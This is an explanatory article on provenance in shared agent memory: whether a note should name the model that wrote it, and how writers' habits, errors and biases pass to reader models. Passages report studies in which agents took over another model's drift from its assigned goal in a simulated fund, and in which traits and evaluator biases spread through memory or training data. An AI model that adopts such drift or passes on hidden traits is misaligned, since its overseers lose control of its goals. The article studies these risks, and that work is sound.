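# Provenance of Learned Knowledge in Multi-Model Systems: Should a Memory Record Which Model Wrote It?

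## Shared memory in systems that use several models

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, calling tools such as a web browser or a command line and reading the results before it takes the next step. The model itself keeps nothing from one task to the next, because its weights (the numbers fixed by training) do not change and the text of the finished task drops out of its context window (the text it can read at one time). Developers therefore give agents a memory outside the model. *Agent memory*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), uses the term for information or execution state that outlasts a single model call and that the agent can use later. This includes saved conversations, files of project instructions and the checkpoints from which an interrupted job resumes. Here, "memory" has a narrower meaning: the lessons a model writes down after a task,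 as text or code, for use in later tasks. Each lesson is called a memory entry, or note, and the store from which the agent retrieves entries is called a memory bank.

Many memory systems assume that the same model writes and reads the notes. Increasingly, a different model reads them, and it may pick up the author's habits, errors and unstated assumptions along with the lesson in a note. One question is therefore whether an entry should carry an author label, a field that identifies the model that wrote it. The label would be one part of a provenance record, a structured account of the evidence behind an entry, its authors, the operations that produced it and when they ran.

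### From a task to a note and back

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a deliberately simple memory system, which makes it a good example. An agent receives a request, for instance to find the date of a customer's first purchase on a shopping site. It clicks through pages until it has an answer or runs out of steps. The full record of the attempt, including reasoning, actions and results, is called the trajectory.

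Because nobody tells the agent whether it succeeded, a model reads the request, the trajectory and the final state of the page, and returns "success" or "failure". A model then extracts lessons, under one set of instructions for successes (why did this work?) and another for failures (what went wrong, and what would prevent it?). Each trajectory yields at most three entries, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the main content. The instructions steer the model away from particular websites and towards advice that applies more widely. A distilled strategy is general advice of this sort that a model extracts from one or more trajectories.

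The system appends the new entries to a file, next to the request and the trajectory they came from. When another request arrives, an embedding model turns it into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system finds the most similar earlier request and pastes the title and content of its entries into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the agent reads before it starts. The agent must then discuss at each step whether to use each entry.

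In this design, the same model acts, judges and extracts the memory entries. The entries don't record which model wrote them, and the prompt introduces them as items "that I accumulated from past interaction". This phrase is accurate only while one model does all the work, and a different model using the memory bank would find nothing in the entries to correct it.

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, name the jobs that ReasoningBank assigns to one model. The actor produces the experience, the writer (*W*) turns it into memory, the reader (*R*) later works with that memory, and an embedder (*E*) handles the search. If we leave out some of their settings, the store built from a history *X* is *S* = Write(*X*; *W*, *E*), and the answer to a new question *q* is Read(*q*; *S*, *R*). The notation shows that *W* and *R* can be different models, and that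 an engineer can change either one while holding the rest fixed.

The memory format determines how much choice the writer has. A system that stores the raw transcript has an actor but no writer, since no model rewords anything. In a fixed schema, the writer only fills a slot, such as the deadline of project A. With free-form notes, as Goyal and Ray point out, the writer decides whether to write "Project A is due Friday", merge the fact into another note, shorten it or leave it out. An author effect is any feature of an entry that would have differed if another model had written it from the same evidence. The evidence must be the same because the actor also limits what the writer can record. If the actor tried only one library, any writer working from that trajectory can report only that library, and the note is narrow because of the actor.

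Many systems add a consolidation stage, in which a model merges, summarises or rewrites existing entries. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a job in which the company's model, Claude, reads a memory store and transcripts of past sessions, then produces a new store with duplicates merged and contradicted entries replaced by the latest value. Some systems also package what they have learned as skills, which are reusable sets of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads when a task needs them.

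### Reading a note is not training on it

All of this is in-context use, meaning that the model reads the entry as part of its prompt and its weights do not change. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of agents with frozen weights, isolates this use well. Each of two models reads the store that the other built. The models can search the store but not write to it, so it stays the same for every task.

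Training one model on another model's output differs from sharing a memory because it changes the model's weights. The influence spreads through the parameters, so no one can trace it to a particular sentence. Engineers also call this training "distillation", although a distilled strategy is only text.

An operator can delete a note, reword it, or show it to only some models. No comparably simple operation exists for a habit that a model acquired in training. Evidence that trained models pick up their teachers' quirks would also not settle whether a model picks up a writer's quirks by reading three sentences in a prompt. Deleting a note does not always remove all its effects, however, because a model that follows the note produces a new trajectory, from which some model writes new notes.

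### Why the reader is often another model

People mix models largely to save money and for convenience. *Rosetta Memory* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for memory that passes between models, observes that a person may use Claude for coding and OpenAI's GPT for writing, and that developers route different steps of a task to different models. A cheap model working on a routine step then reads a note that an expensive model wrote at a hard step, or the other way round.

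Replacing a model produces the same situation more slowly. Goyal and Ray note that a useful store may grow for months or years, while the models that use it change much sooner, for reasons that include price, speed, safety and a provider's decision to retire an old version. Rebuilding every entry after each change can be costly, and the original evidence may no longer exist, so the new model takes over the old store.

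Memory can also be shared between people. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, imagine an organisation whose employees each have their own instance of an agent. One employee's coding procedure may be useful to everyone, while the same employee's naming convention may not be. They focus on users' preferences, but deciding what to share poses the same problem when the preference belongs to a model. Skills can also be shared across models. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports on a skill memory that was developed on one mid-sized model and then transferred unchanged to other models.

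Products already have the necessary infrastructure. GitHub (2026), in *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*, describes a memory shared by three coding tools: an agent that writes code, one that reviews it, and a command-line assistant. In GitHub's sample entry, the reviewing agent records that a version number must match across three files. The entry has fields for subject, fact, citations and reason, and the citations point to exact lines of code. Before another agent applies the entry, GitHub prompts it to check those lines. If the code contradicts the entry, the agent should store a corrected version. If the entry is accurate and proves useful, the agent should store it again to refresh its date. Entries expire after 28 days, according to GitHub's (2026) announcement of the public preview. GitHub also turned the feature on by default for individual Pro and Pro+ subscribers,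 who can opt out (GitHub, *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026).

None of the four fields records the entry's author. GitHub distinguishes between agents but does not discuss which models run them, so its account does not establish that the writer and reader are different models in any given case, but if they are, the entry will not show it.

OpenAI's *Memories* explains how Codex, the company's coding agent, turns earlier conversations into memory files and injects them into later sessions. Users can set which model extracts memories from each conversation and, separately, which model consolidates them. A user could therefore have one model do the original work, a second extract memories from it, a third consolidate them and a fourth read the result. This is probably not the usual case. According to OpenAI's *Chronicle*, the documentation for a related feature,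 that feature uses the user's default Codex model unless the user configures another.

### An invented example: the date note

Suppose that a company uses an agent to clean up sales files from several offices. A strong, expensive model takes the first batch. The import script fails on the date column, the model repairs it, and afterwards it writes this entry:

> Date parsing failed; use library X, rewrite the parser, then check.

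A month later a cheaper model takes the next batch, and the system places the note in its prompt.

The note is based on a fact about the task, which is that some offices' files put the day first in dates and others put the month first. Any model that processed those files would have had the same problem, although another might have written a more helpful note that explained the problem explicitly.

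The strong model's choice of library X is a preference, meaning a choice it makes more often than the evidence justifies. Other libraries would have worked equally well. The preference may be harmless, and the advice to use library X saves time if the company has it installed. But if the cheaper model handles a different library more reliably, following the advice makes its work less reliable.

The strong model wrote "check" in the note without explaining how. When it checks, it always picks out ambiguous dates such as 03/04/2025 and compares them with the order numbers beside them to see whether the orders still run in sequence. The cheaper model may run the script, get no error message and move on, leaving 3 April entered as 4 March in half of the files.

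Omissions of this kind also occur in practice. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) studies agents that control robot arms and write notes on their own performance. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, always closes the gripper fully on an object it has lifted but never mentions this in its notes.

### What to do about the author

One response is to make entries author-neutral, so that they need no label. A better date note would list the mixed formats, leave the choice of library open and write out the check. But someone has to write that version, and if a model does, its own habits enter the note. *MemCollab* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system built for this problem, compares several models' attempts at the same task to filter out what is peculiar to one of them.

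A system can also label entries with the model that wrote them and act on the labels. A retrieval rule might rank notes higher if they come from models similar to the model reading them. If the strong model tends to leave its checks implicit, a rewriting step might expand "then check" before a weaker model sees it. This use requires the most of the label, because the writing model's name has to predict something about the note that the system can use.

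A more modest proposal is to keep the label only for audits. The reader never sees it and retrieval ignores it, but if the date note is found to have corrupted a quarter's sales figures, an engineer can find every other note by the same author. AAIF lists the user, agent, source or tool that produced an entry among the things a shared memory has to account for, and Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* offers audit logs for stores that several agents share. However, recording an agent's name is not the same as recording its model. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) attaches to each entry the contributing user and agents, the resources they used and the time, and checks permissions against these records. In its experiments every agent ran on GPT-4o, so the agent field could not have separated one model's notes from another's.

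Another option is to ignore which model wrote an entry and test each entry on the model that will read it. For example, one could try the cheaper model with the date note on a few files with known answers, and keep the note if the results improve. Copilot's citation check is somewhat similar, but it tests whether an entry agrees with the code rather than whether it helps the agent that reads it.

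### What the case for a working label requires

A label naming the model that wrote a note takes up only a few bytes. But if the label decides which notes a reader receives, or how a system rewrites them, its usefulness depends on several claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. Entries contain author effects. Given the same trajectory, two models write notes that differ consistently, by more than one model's notes differ from run to run. The comparison with repeated runs is essential: Ouyang and colleagues have their extractor sample with some randomness, so even a single model would not write the date note the same way twice.

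2. Author effects change how well a different reader performs, and the size or direction of the change depends on who the reader is. The part of an entry's usefulness that depends on the pairing of writer and reader, and not on either alone, is the writer–reader interaction. Without it, a quality score on each entry would do the label's work. A weak model that reads a strong model's notes is the pairing where cost-saving makes the issue most pressing.

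3. The author's identity adds information that the notes themselves do not supply. Ten notes in favour of library X look like ten pieces of evidence, but if one model wrote them all, they may be one habit recorded ten times. The author's influence also has to survive consolidation, or there is little left to label.

4. Someone can record authorship accurately. Where one model acted, another wrote and a third merged the result with older notes, a single name is wrong or at best incomplete.

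5. Knowing the author makes it possible to correct for the author, and to do so better or more cheaply than methods that never look at the name.

6. The reader does better when it sees the name. Only a visible label needs this claim, since a retrieval rule can use the field without showing it to the reader.

An audit label needs much less than this, only accurate records and a reasonable chance that someone will want to trace a bad batch of notes to its source. Testing could remain the best policy even if author effects turned out to be large, because a test measures the outcome directly, whatever caused it. But testing works less well on tasks where success can't easily be told from failure. In the date note example, the script finishes without an error, and the dates with swapped months look like any others.

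## What a memory inherits from the model that wrote it

The definition of an author effect rests on an imagined swap of writers over the same evidence. Because a single model's notes also vary, the swap has to compare rates and not single notes. Let P(*f* | *x*, *W*) be the probability that writer *W*, working from evidence *x*, produces a note with feature *f*. The size of the author effect, measured against another writer *W′*, is

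P(*f* | *x*, *W*) − P(*f* | *x*, *W′*).

Suppose the strong model in the date example would name library X in 90% of its notes on that trajectory, and the cheaper model in 30%. The choice of model then has an effect of 60 percentage points. We can't prove this effect from a single note, because the cheaper model sometimes names library X too. But if each model wrote half of the notes, a note that names library X is three times as likely to come from the strong model as from the cheaper one.

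The result depends on the choice of *W′*. If every available model would recommend library X, there is no author effect, even if the advice is poor. An author label would not help anyone spot the poor advice in that case.

Holding the evidence fixed leaves out the actor's habits. Chang and colleagues write a trajectory as *τ* = *f*(*s*, *b*), where *s* is the reasoning the task requires and *b* is the agent's own bias, such as stylistic preferences and heuristic shortcuts. This bias is present before any note is written, and a faithful writer will pass it on, so a note written by one model can carry another model's habits. The distinction between actor and writer hardly matters when the same model does both, as in ReasoningBank. It matters for interpreting the evidence, because many experiments store whole trajectories and therefore test what the actor contributes.

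### Five kinds of author effect

Style covers wording, length and layout. One model writes "Date parsing failed; use library X", and another writes half a page with headings. The difference may only affect how much space the note takes up in the reader's prompt. In systems that search the text of the notes, though, wording also affects which notes the search returns.

A second kind is a preference for certain tools and methods, such as using library X or rewriting a parser when changing one setting would be enough.

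A memory can also inherit the model's errors and blind spots. A model that misreads the sales files may write that every office puts the month first, which is false. A blind spot leads to an omission rather than a false statement. For example, GPT-6 Astra's robot notes never mention that it closes the gripper fully.

Some notes also contain assumptions about the reader's ability. For example, "then check" is a complete instruction only for a model that already knows what to check.

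Finally, a memory can inherit its writer's views about what counts as a good result. Suppose an import took two hours and got one date in ten thousand wrong. One writer might conclude that the agent should check every row next time, and another that the default settings are good enough. Neither lesson is false, but they set different standards for the next agent.

Some of these inherited traits are easier for a reviewer to find than others. A reviewer can catch a false claim by checking it against the files, and can see a named library in the note itself. To find a missing step, the reviewer has to compare the note with the trajectory. An evaluative leaning may be noticeable only across many notes by the same model.

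### A shortcut that works for its author

Suppose a strong model can write correct calls to a library without reading the documentation. It saves the memory "Skip the documentation; reading it takes twenty steps and adds nothing." This is true for the strong model, but a weaker model follows the advice and passes a function an argument that doesn't exist.

The result of the swap test on this note depends on what the weaker model would have written about the same trajectory. It might have drawn the same lesson, since skipping the documentation worked. In that case, the shortcut comes from the actor, not the writer. If the weaker model would have added "confirm the arguments first", the missing warning is an author effect. Either way, checking the note against the evidence reveals no mistake, because the advice is correct for a model that the note does not name.

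Whether a note contains an author effect is therefore a separate question from whether it does harm. The first depends on the writer and the evidence, and the second on the note and the reader. Let *U*(*m*, *R*) be the change in reader *R*'s success rate when note *m* is in its prompt. For the shortcut, *U* is positive for the author and negative for the weaker model, so calling the note "biased" is incomplete without naming the reader. The false claim about the month lowers *U* for any reader that believes it. Bias in factual statements can be judged by checking them against the world, but bias in advice depends partly on the reader.

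This is a problem for filters that try to separate *s* from *b*. Chang and colleagues assume that successful attempts at a task share a similar *s*, and they keep what distinguishes a preferred trajectory from an unpreferred one. If the strong model skipped the documentation and succeeded, while the weaker one read it and failed for some other reason, the comparison could attribute the success to the shortcut. A conditional note would be safer, such as "Skip the documentation if you can write the call from memory; otherwise, read the page on date formats." A model can write such a note only if it anticipates that its reader may lack an ability it has.

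### Text identifies its author

The best evidence that models leave traces in text comes from Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*. They collected 11,000 responses each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, using the same prompts for every model. They then trained a classifier on 10,000 responses per model to identify which model wrote a response, and tested it on the rest. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. This is close to the swap test, since the input is the same and only the model changes.

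In the same experiments, two responses by one model to the same prompt scored 0.660 on average on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap between two texts, while responses by two different models scored 0.499. When Sun and colleagues used a classifier to tell apart responses sampled from one model with different settings, it did little better than chance. Models in the same family were harder to separate than unrelated ones. Accuracy fell to 59.8% for four sizes of Qwen2.5, where guessing would give 25%.

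To find out where the signal lies, Sun and colleagues altered the text and trained new classifiers on the altered versions. Accuracy was still 88.9% after they shuffled the words of each response, so word choice alone reveals a lot about which model wrote a response. ChatGPT favours "certainly" and "such as", and Claude favours "according to" and "based on". When they blanked out all the words and kept only headings, bullet points and other formatting, accuracy was 73.1%. It was 91.4% after another model paraphrased the responses and 91.8% after it translated them into Chinese, but 58.1% after it summarised them.

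The figure for summaries is the most relevant to memory because many notes summarize a longer record. An outside model wrote all the summaries, so the classifier had to rely on what the original texts included rather than how they were phrased. This suggests that an actor's traces can partly survive when a different model writes the note.

Notes are short, but that may do little to hide which model wrote them. Accuracy in identifying the model was already around 50% from the first token (a word or part of a word) of a response and levelled off at about 256 tokens. These were chat answers by models that have since been replaced, and a fixed template such as ReasoningBank's gives the writer less freedom. However, instructions to write a single short paragraph lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 93.0% in a group of four smaller models, so a template probably weakens the signal without removing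 it.

This method of recognising authors also works only when the author is on a known list. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data and then showed the classifier Grok's responses, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. Text that reveals which model wrote it is also not necessarily harmful, since a reader can ignore a telltale word such as "certainly".

Differences in behaviour may matter more. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) uses factor analysis, a statistical method that reduces many features to a few dimensions, to derive a behavioural profile for each model from real trajectories. The profiles cover how agents act and communicate. They change from one generation of models to the next, so a label that gives only the model's family would not capture the differences.

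### Preferences for libraries and tools

A model's preferences for tools are easier to connect to what its notes recommend. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to write the initial code for five kinds of project, 100 times each, using prompts that didn't name a library. For the deep-learning project, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used PyTorch every time, GPT-4o-mini used TensorFlow 97 times, and Mistral-7B used Keras every time. These libraries do much the same job, so a note recommending Keras may reflect the preferences of the model that wrote it more than the needs of the project.

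For the database project, however, all eight models chose the library SQLAlchemy in at least 99 of 100 attempts. They also behaved alike on 525 smaller programming tasks. NumPy, a library for numerical work, appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. Using NumPy where it isn't needed is a bias, but the models share it, so having a different model write the memory would change little. If notes by several models agreed, the habit would look like good advice.

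Twist and colleagues also asked the models to rank the best libraries for each project, and found that the rankings only weakly predicted which libraries the models then used. In memory, a skill that includes a script is likely to contain the library the model habitually uses, while general advice may name one that the model recommends but seldom chooses. A model's coding record is therefore not enough to infer the preferences in its notes.

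Amplifying, a company that studies which tools coding agents choose, has published more recent figures. For *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) sent Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests in real code repositories, using three models. In 12 of 20 categories, the agent's answers included custom code in place of an existing product. In Amplifying's later study, *What Fable Actually Chooses*, custom code made up 21.4% of picks by Anthropic's Fable model and 20.5% of picks by Opus 4.8, compared with 11% two generations earlier. The company concludes that the habit is common to a generation of models rather than specific to one model. Fable picked Stripe for payments every time, but in 13 of the 20 categories the top pick depended on the other technology in the project. A strong preference can therefore still depend on the evidence. Both studies cover only Anthropic's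 models, so they can't show whether another company's model would have chosen differently.

A model writing a memory may be unable to tell that a choice was only a preference. *BiasBusters* (2025), a benchmark of bias in choosing among equivalent tools, reports from a preliminary inspection that models often give no explicit reason for their choices. Without a stated reason, a trajectory shows that the agent used library X and that the task succeeded, but not whether another library would have worked as well.

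### How a trace changes what the reader does

A note can influence the model that reads it by telling it what to do, such as which library to use, by giving it an example to imitate, or by misleading it through an omission. *Model Hypnosis* (2026) reports that inconspicuous words in a prompt, chosen for the purpose, can shift a model's answers and often work on other models too.

Imitation has the most detailed evidence. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that store each request together with what they did in response. When a new request arrives, the system shows the model the most similar past records as examples. The three agents ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records (2,392 tasks), one planned a car's path (2,000 cases), and one identified attacks on a network (1,200 cases). The study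 compared a fixed memory with three ways of letting it grow. Scores are percentages.

| What enters the memory | Hospital records, accuracy | Driving, success rate | Network attacks, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Every attempt | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Attempts that a model judges good | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Attempts that pass a check against the known answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

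Storing everything was worse than learning nothing, though the difference was negligible for network attacks. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to what they call the experience-following property, meaning that when a new request closely resembles a retrieved one, the agent's output closely resembles the stored output. They also observed this property with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

The correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, because similar requests tend to have similar correct answers even without a memory. To address this, Xiong and colleagues kept the driving agent's retrieved cases but replaced the model's recorded paths with the correct ones. Performance differed immediately, so the agent was using the content of the records. When the memory stored every attempt, or every attempt that a model approved, the gap widened during the run. An agent that copies a flawed record produces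 another flawed record, which the system also stores. With the strict check, the agent started behind the version with corrected records and overtook it after about 2,000 cases.

In the version published at ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) add that some executions that look correct are of limited use as experience, or even misleading. The shortcut past the documentation could be one of them.

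These findings concern records of what an agent did, and in most runs the same model wrote and read them. The study shows that models reproduce what they read in memory, including errors. It leaves open whether they would reproduce another model's errors as readily, or follow short general advice as closely as a worked example.

Memory can also pass on a general disposition, such as caution. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) studies agents that should recognise when a question has no answer. Memory built on one set of questions often made an agent more cautious on another set, without reliably improving its decisions. This caution may, however, have come from the questions rather than from the model that wrote the entries.

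*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more drastic transfer, in a simulated world where agents exchange messages. The experimenters gave one agent another agent's memory store and conversation history but left its persona prompt (the text that describes its character) unchanged. They then compared the vocabulary of its reasoning with the donor's, on a scale where 0 means no overlap in distinctive words. Similarity to the donor rose from 0.01 to 0.47 in one transplant and to 0.22 in another, and every reasoning turn was closer to the donor's than to the agent's own normal narration. The recipient could see the donor's whole past, including its topics and much of its phrasing, so three sentences of advice might have very little effect by comparison.

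### Memory Contagion

In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) tried to isolate a single evaluator bias and follow it through a memory. For each task, a source agent wrote four answers and an evaluator picked the one to keep. One evaluator preferred longer answers, another preferred answers with signals of authority such as "studies show", and a neutral one served as the comparison. Liu stored the chosen answers in a biased or a clean memory and gave each memory to a second agent. The main test used what Liu calls oracle consolidation, which merges entries into the memory without losing information, so any difference between the memories had to come from the answers rather than from careless summarising.

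Liu scores the second agent's answers with the biased memory and with the clean one. The measure of how much the agent's behaviour differs, Γ, is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores, which is the smallest average amount by which the scores in one set must move to match the other. If the scores were 2, 4 and 6 with the clean memory and 3, 5 and 7 with the biased one, Γ would be 1.

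Γ for length averaged 13.18 over three runs on DeepSeek V4-Chat (95% confidence interval 9.05 to 21.10). It fell to 2.03 when a language model consolidated the memory instead, perhaps because summaries shorten long answers. But Γ was 0.00 for DeepSeek V4-Pro and, in a single exploratory run, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Liu concludes that the effect depends on the generation of the model.

The abstract seems to contradict itself on authority bias. It first reports a Γ of 11.45 with perfect consolidation, then says the bias did not spread in any controlled experiment, with a Γ of 0.00. The 11.45 comes from one exploratory run, which used different tasks and a configuration that Liu later dropped. The 0.00 comes from 15 controlled runs, three in each of five configurations. Liu states that the 11.45 did not replicate and is not a confirmed finding, so 0.00 is the result to use. The paper's curve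 showing how authority bias grows with the share of biased memories comes from the same unreplicated run and should also be set aside.

Even the 0.00 is hard to interpret. Liu notes that in the runs on open-ended questions, the candidate answers scored similarly however many signals of authority they contained. If the evaluator barely distinguished between them, its choices may have put little authority bias into the memory, and the runs would then provide little evidence about whether readers pick it up.

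The size of the length effect is also hard to interpret. Liu defines evaluator scores as lying between 0 and 1, so two sets of scores can't differ by 13. The answers selected for length averaged 298 words, against 290 for the others, a small difference to produce a large effect. The sign of the result is more useful than its size. One model's answers changed when its memory contained answers chosen for their length, while two other models' scores did not.

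The bias came from the evaluator, so a label naming the writer would not have revealed it. The model that judges success in ReasoningBank could pass on its biases in the same way, even if the writer adds none of its own.

### Taking over another model's goal

Evaluative leanings have had a more direct test, with a real change of model partway through a task. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used a simulated investment fund in which the agent's instructions tell it to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders press it to favour low emissions. At each step they measure drift as

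GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget.

An agent scores 0 if all its money is in the right stocks, 0.5 if the money is split evenly, and 1 if it is all in the wrong stocks.

Under pressure, GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal over 30 steps, while the newer models showed essentially no drift when they worked alone. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models continue one of GPT-4o-mini's drifting runs for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically appeared to recognise the right goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal, and GPT-5-mini had trouble when the instructions were less explicit. A model's behaviour on its own was therefore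 a poor guide to how it continued another model's record.

The newer models inherited a portfolio as well as a transcript. In a related experiment where the goal changed partway through, several models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they already held. Some of the measured drift is therefore a failure to undo earlier actions, and need not mean that the model has adopted a different goal. An agent reading a note in a fresh task would have no such stocks to sell.

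The record's author may matter less than its content. Menon and colleagues also had models pursue one goal for 15 steps, then rewrote the models' instructions to demand the opposite. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, even though this time they had written the record themselves. GPT-4o-mini's authorship mattered in the takeover because GPT-4o-mini was the model that had drifted, and there is no sign that its drift was especially likely to spread. The effect also carried over unevenly to a second setting, a simulated emergency room. In both cases, the models read a full transcript presented as the history of the current task. A model would more easily recognise a note such as "balance profit against emissions" as advice and compare it with its instructions.

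### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the experiments so far, the trace is at least visible to someone who looks for it. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through text that does not mention it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) first reported the effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A model called the teacher receives a system prompt telling it to love cats, then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. The experimenters discard any output that contains anything other than numbers. They then train a second copy of the model, the student, on the remaining outputs, without the prompt about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "cat".

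Nief and colleagues cite a hypothesis that raising the probability of some tokens in a model unavoidably raises the probability of other, unrelated tokens. A teacher model with a preference for cats would therefore generate slightly different numbers, and training a student to match those numbers would make it favour cats too. The numbers contain no hidden message that a person could find. Other work they cite traces the transfer to the places where teacher and student would have predicted different tokens. When experimenters left those tokens out of training, the effect vanished.

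If this explanation is right, transfer should be strongest between copies of the same model, and the follow-up studies mostly fit this. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports training two students on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen model that had been told to love cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) also finds statistically significant transfer between small models with different architectures, for preferences about trees and colours. A shared base model therefore makes a large difference but isn't necessary. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) adds that transfer across models is possible when the training prompts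 cover a broad range of subjects, as ordinary text does.

The traits need not be trivial. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters answered general instructions, and a student trained on those answers became better at counting letters. The student's accuracy reached 59.8% in the most favourable set-up, while a control student in the main experiment scored 26.6%. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits can pass even through the scores a judge gives during training, when the data contains no text by the judge.

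The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small set of added weights, a common method called LoRA, but not when they trained the whole model. It depended on the prompt too. In one setting, a Qwen student named wolves as its preference 50.4% of the time when the system prompt matched the one from training and 12.9% of the time when the prompt was empty, compared with a baseline of 8.9%. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the basic result but finds that some models don't show it.

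All of these students learned from thousands of examples in training, while a memory entry adds a few hundred words to a prompt. The proposed mechanism, in which training on one set of tokens also shifts the probabilities of others, has no obvious counterpart when a model only reads text. This is a reason to doubt that a memory entry could pass on a love of cats through a list of numbers, but it doesn't rule it out, since models do adapt to patterns in their prompts. Emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely, is also an effect of training, so it may not carry over to memory entries either.

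Training can also pass on visible habits. Sun and colleagues trained two copies of a base model, one on Llama's responses and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the resulting models apart 98.9% of the time. An operator who trains a model on a memory bank therefore takes on a different and better documented risk than one who only puts entries in prompts.

### Which traits pass by reading

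The best-supported finding about reading memories is that agents repeat recorded actions, including mistaken ones, and that some continue a course another model began. Memory can also pass on a style or disposition, but the evidence for this is weaker. The length preference appeared in only one of three models and came from an evaluator. The caution about unanswerable questions may have come from the questions themselves, and the change of voice followed the transplant of an agent's entire history.

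The evidence on tool preferences has the opposite gap. The experiments show that models differ in the libraries they choose, and a reader told to use Keras will presumably often do so, but they do not follow a preference from one model's trajectory into its note and then into another model's code. Assumptions about the reader's ability are even harder to trace, because they show up mostly in what a note omits. For traits that leave no visible sign in the text, the positive results come from training.

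*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that memories from other models helped coding agents, but less than memories the agents had generated themselves. This is an indirect hint that a memory carries something specific to the model that wrote it. The paper suggests that the memories may contain model-specific biases, but the lower score doesn't show which kind of trace is responsible, or whether it came from the model that wrote the memory or the model that acted in the trajectory. Finding out would take an experiment in which two models write notes from the same trajectory and a third model reads them. The experimenter would check whether the reader's choices moved towards those of the particular model whose note it had read, as well as whether its score changed.

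## Experiments that exchange the writer and the reader

An experimenter can have several models write notes and then give every model's notes to every reader. The scores fill a table with one row for each writer and one column for each reader. If *Y*(*w*, *r*) is the average score of reader *r* with writer *w*'s notes, then

*Y*(*w*, *r*) = μ + α(*w*) + β(*r*) + γ(*w*, *r*) + chance variation.

Here μ is the average of the whole table. The writer effect, α(*w*), is the difference between a writer's row average and μ, so it is high for a model whose notes help readers in general. The reader effect, β(*r*), is the same difference for a column, and it is high for a model that does well with anyone's notes. What remains is the writer–reader interaction:

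γ(*w*, *r*) = *Y*(*w*, *r*) − row average − column average + μ.

In this invented example, two models read each other's notes and their own:

| | Reader A | Reader B | Writer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer A | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Writer B | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Reader's average | 65 | 55 | 60 |

Both writers average 60, so a quality score would be the same for both. Yet each reader does 10 points better with its own notes than with the other model's. For A reading its own notes, the interaction is 70 − 60 − 65 + 60 = 5. The interaction is also 5 for B reading its own notes, and −5 in the other two cells. A system that gives each reader its own notes averages 65, while one that uses a single writer for both readers averages 60.

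If the interaction between writer and reader were zero for every pair, the system could measure an entry's quality by testing it on any one reader. If the interaction is large, the system must identify which model wrote the entry and which will read it, or test the entry on each reader separately.

Some interactions between writer and reader, however, do not change which notes a system should retrieve. Suppose reader A scored 80 and reader B scored 65 with writer A's notes, while both still scored 60 with writer B's. Writer A's notes would help reader A more than reader B, but they would be the better choice for both, and a quality score would be enough to select them. The pairing matters for retrieval when different readers do best with different writers' notes, or when notes that help one reader leave another worse off than having no notes. An exchange experiment therefore also needs each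 reader's score without notes.

A useful summary of such a table is the same-model lead, which is the average score of models reading their own notes minus the average score of all the mixed pairs (10 points in the invented example). When the same models serve as writers and readers, good writing alone can't produce a lead, because each model counts equally as a writer and as a reader in both averages. The writer and reader effects cancel out, leaving the interaction and chance.

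### Different writers, different answers

Yang and colleagues ran several diagnostic tests before building their system for passing memory between models. The questions came from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, which require a model to combine facts from several passages. One question asks which of two films has the younger director. A model working on it noted that one director was born in 1965 and that it still had to look up the other's birth year. These notes are for working through a single question, unlike the lessons that a system like ReasoningBank saves for later tasks.

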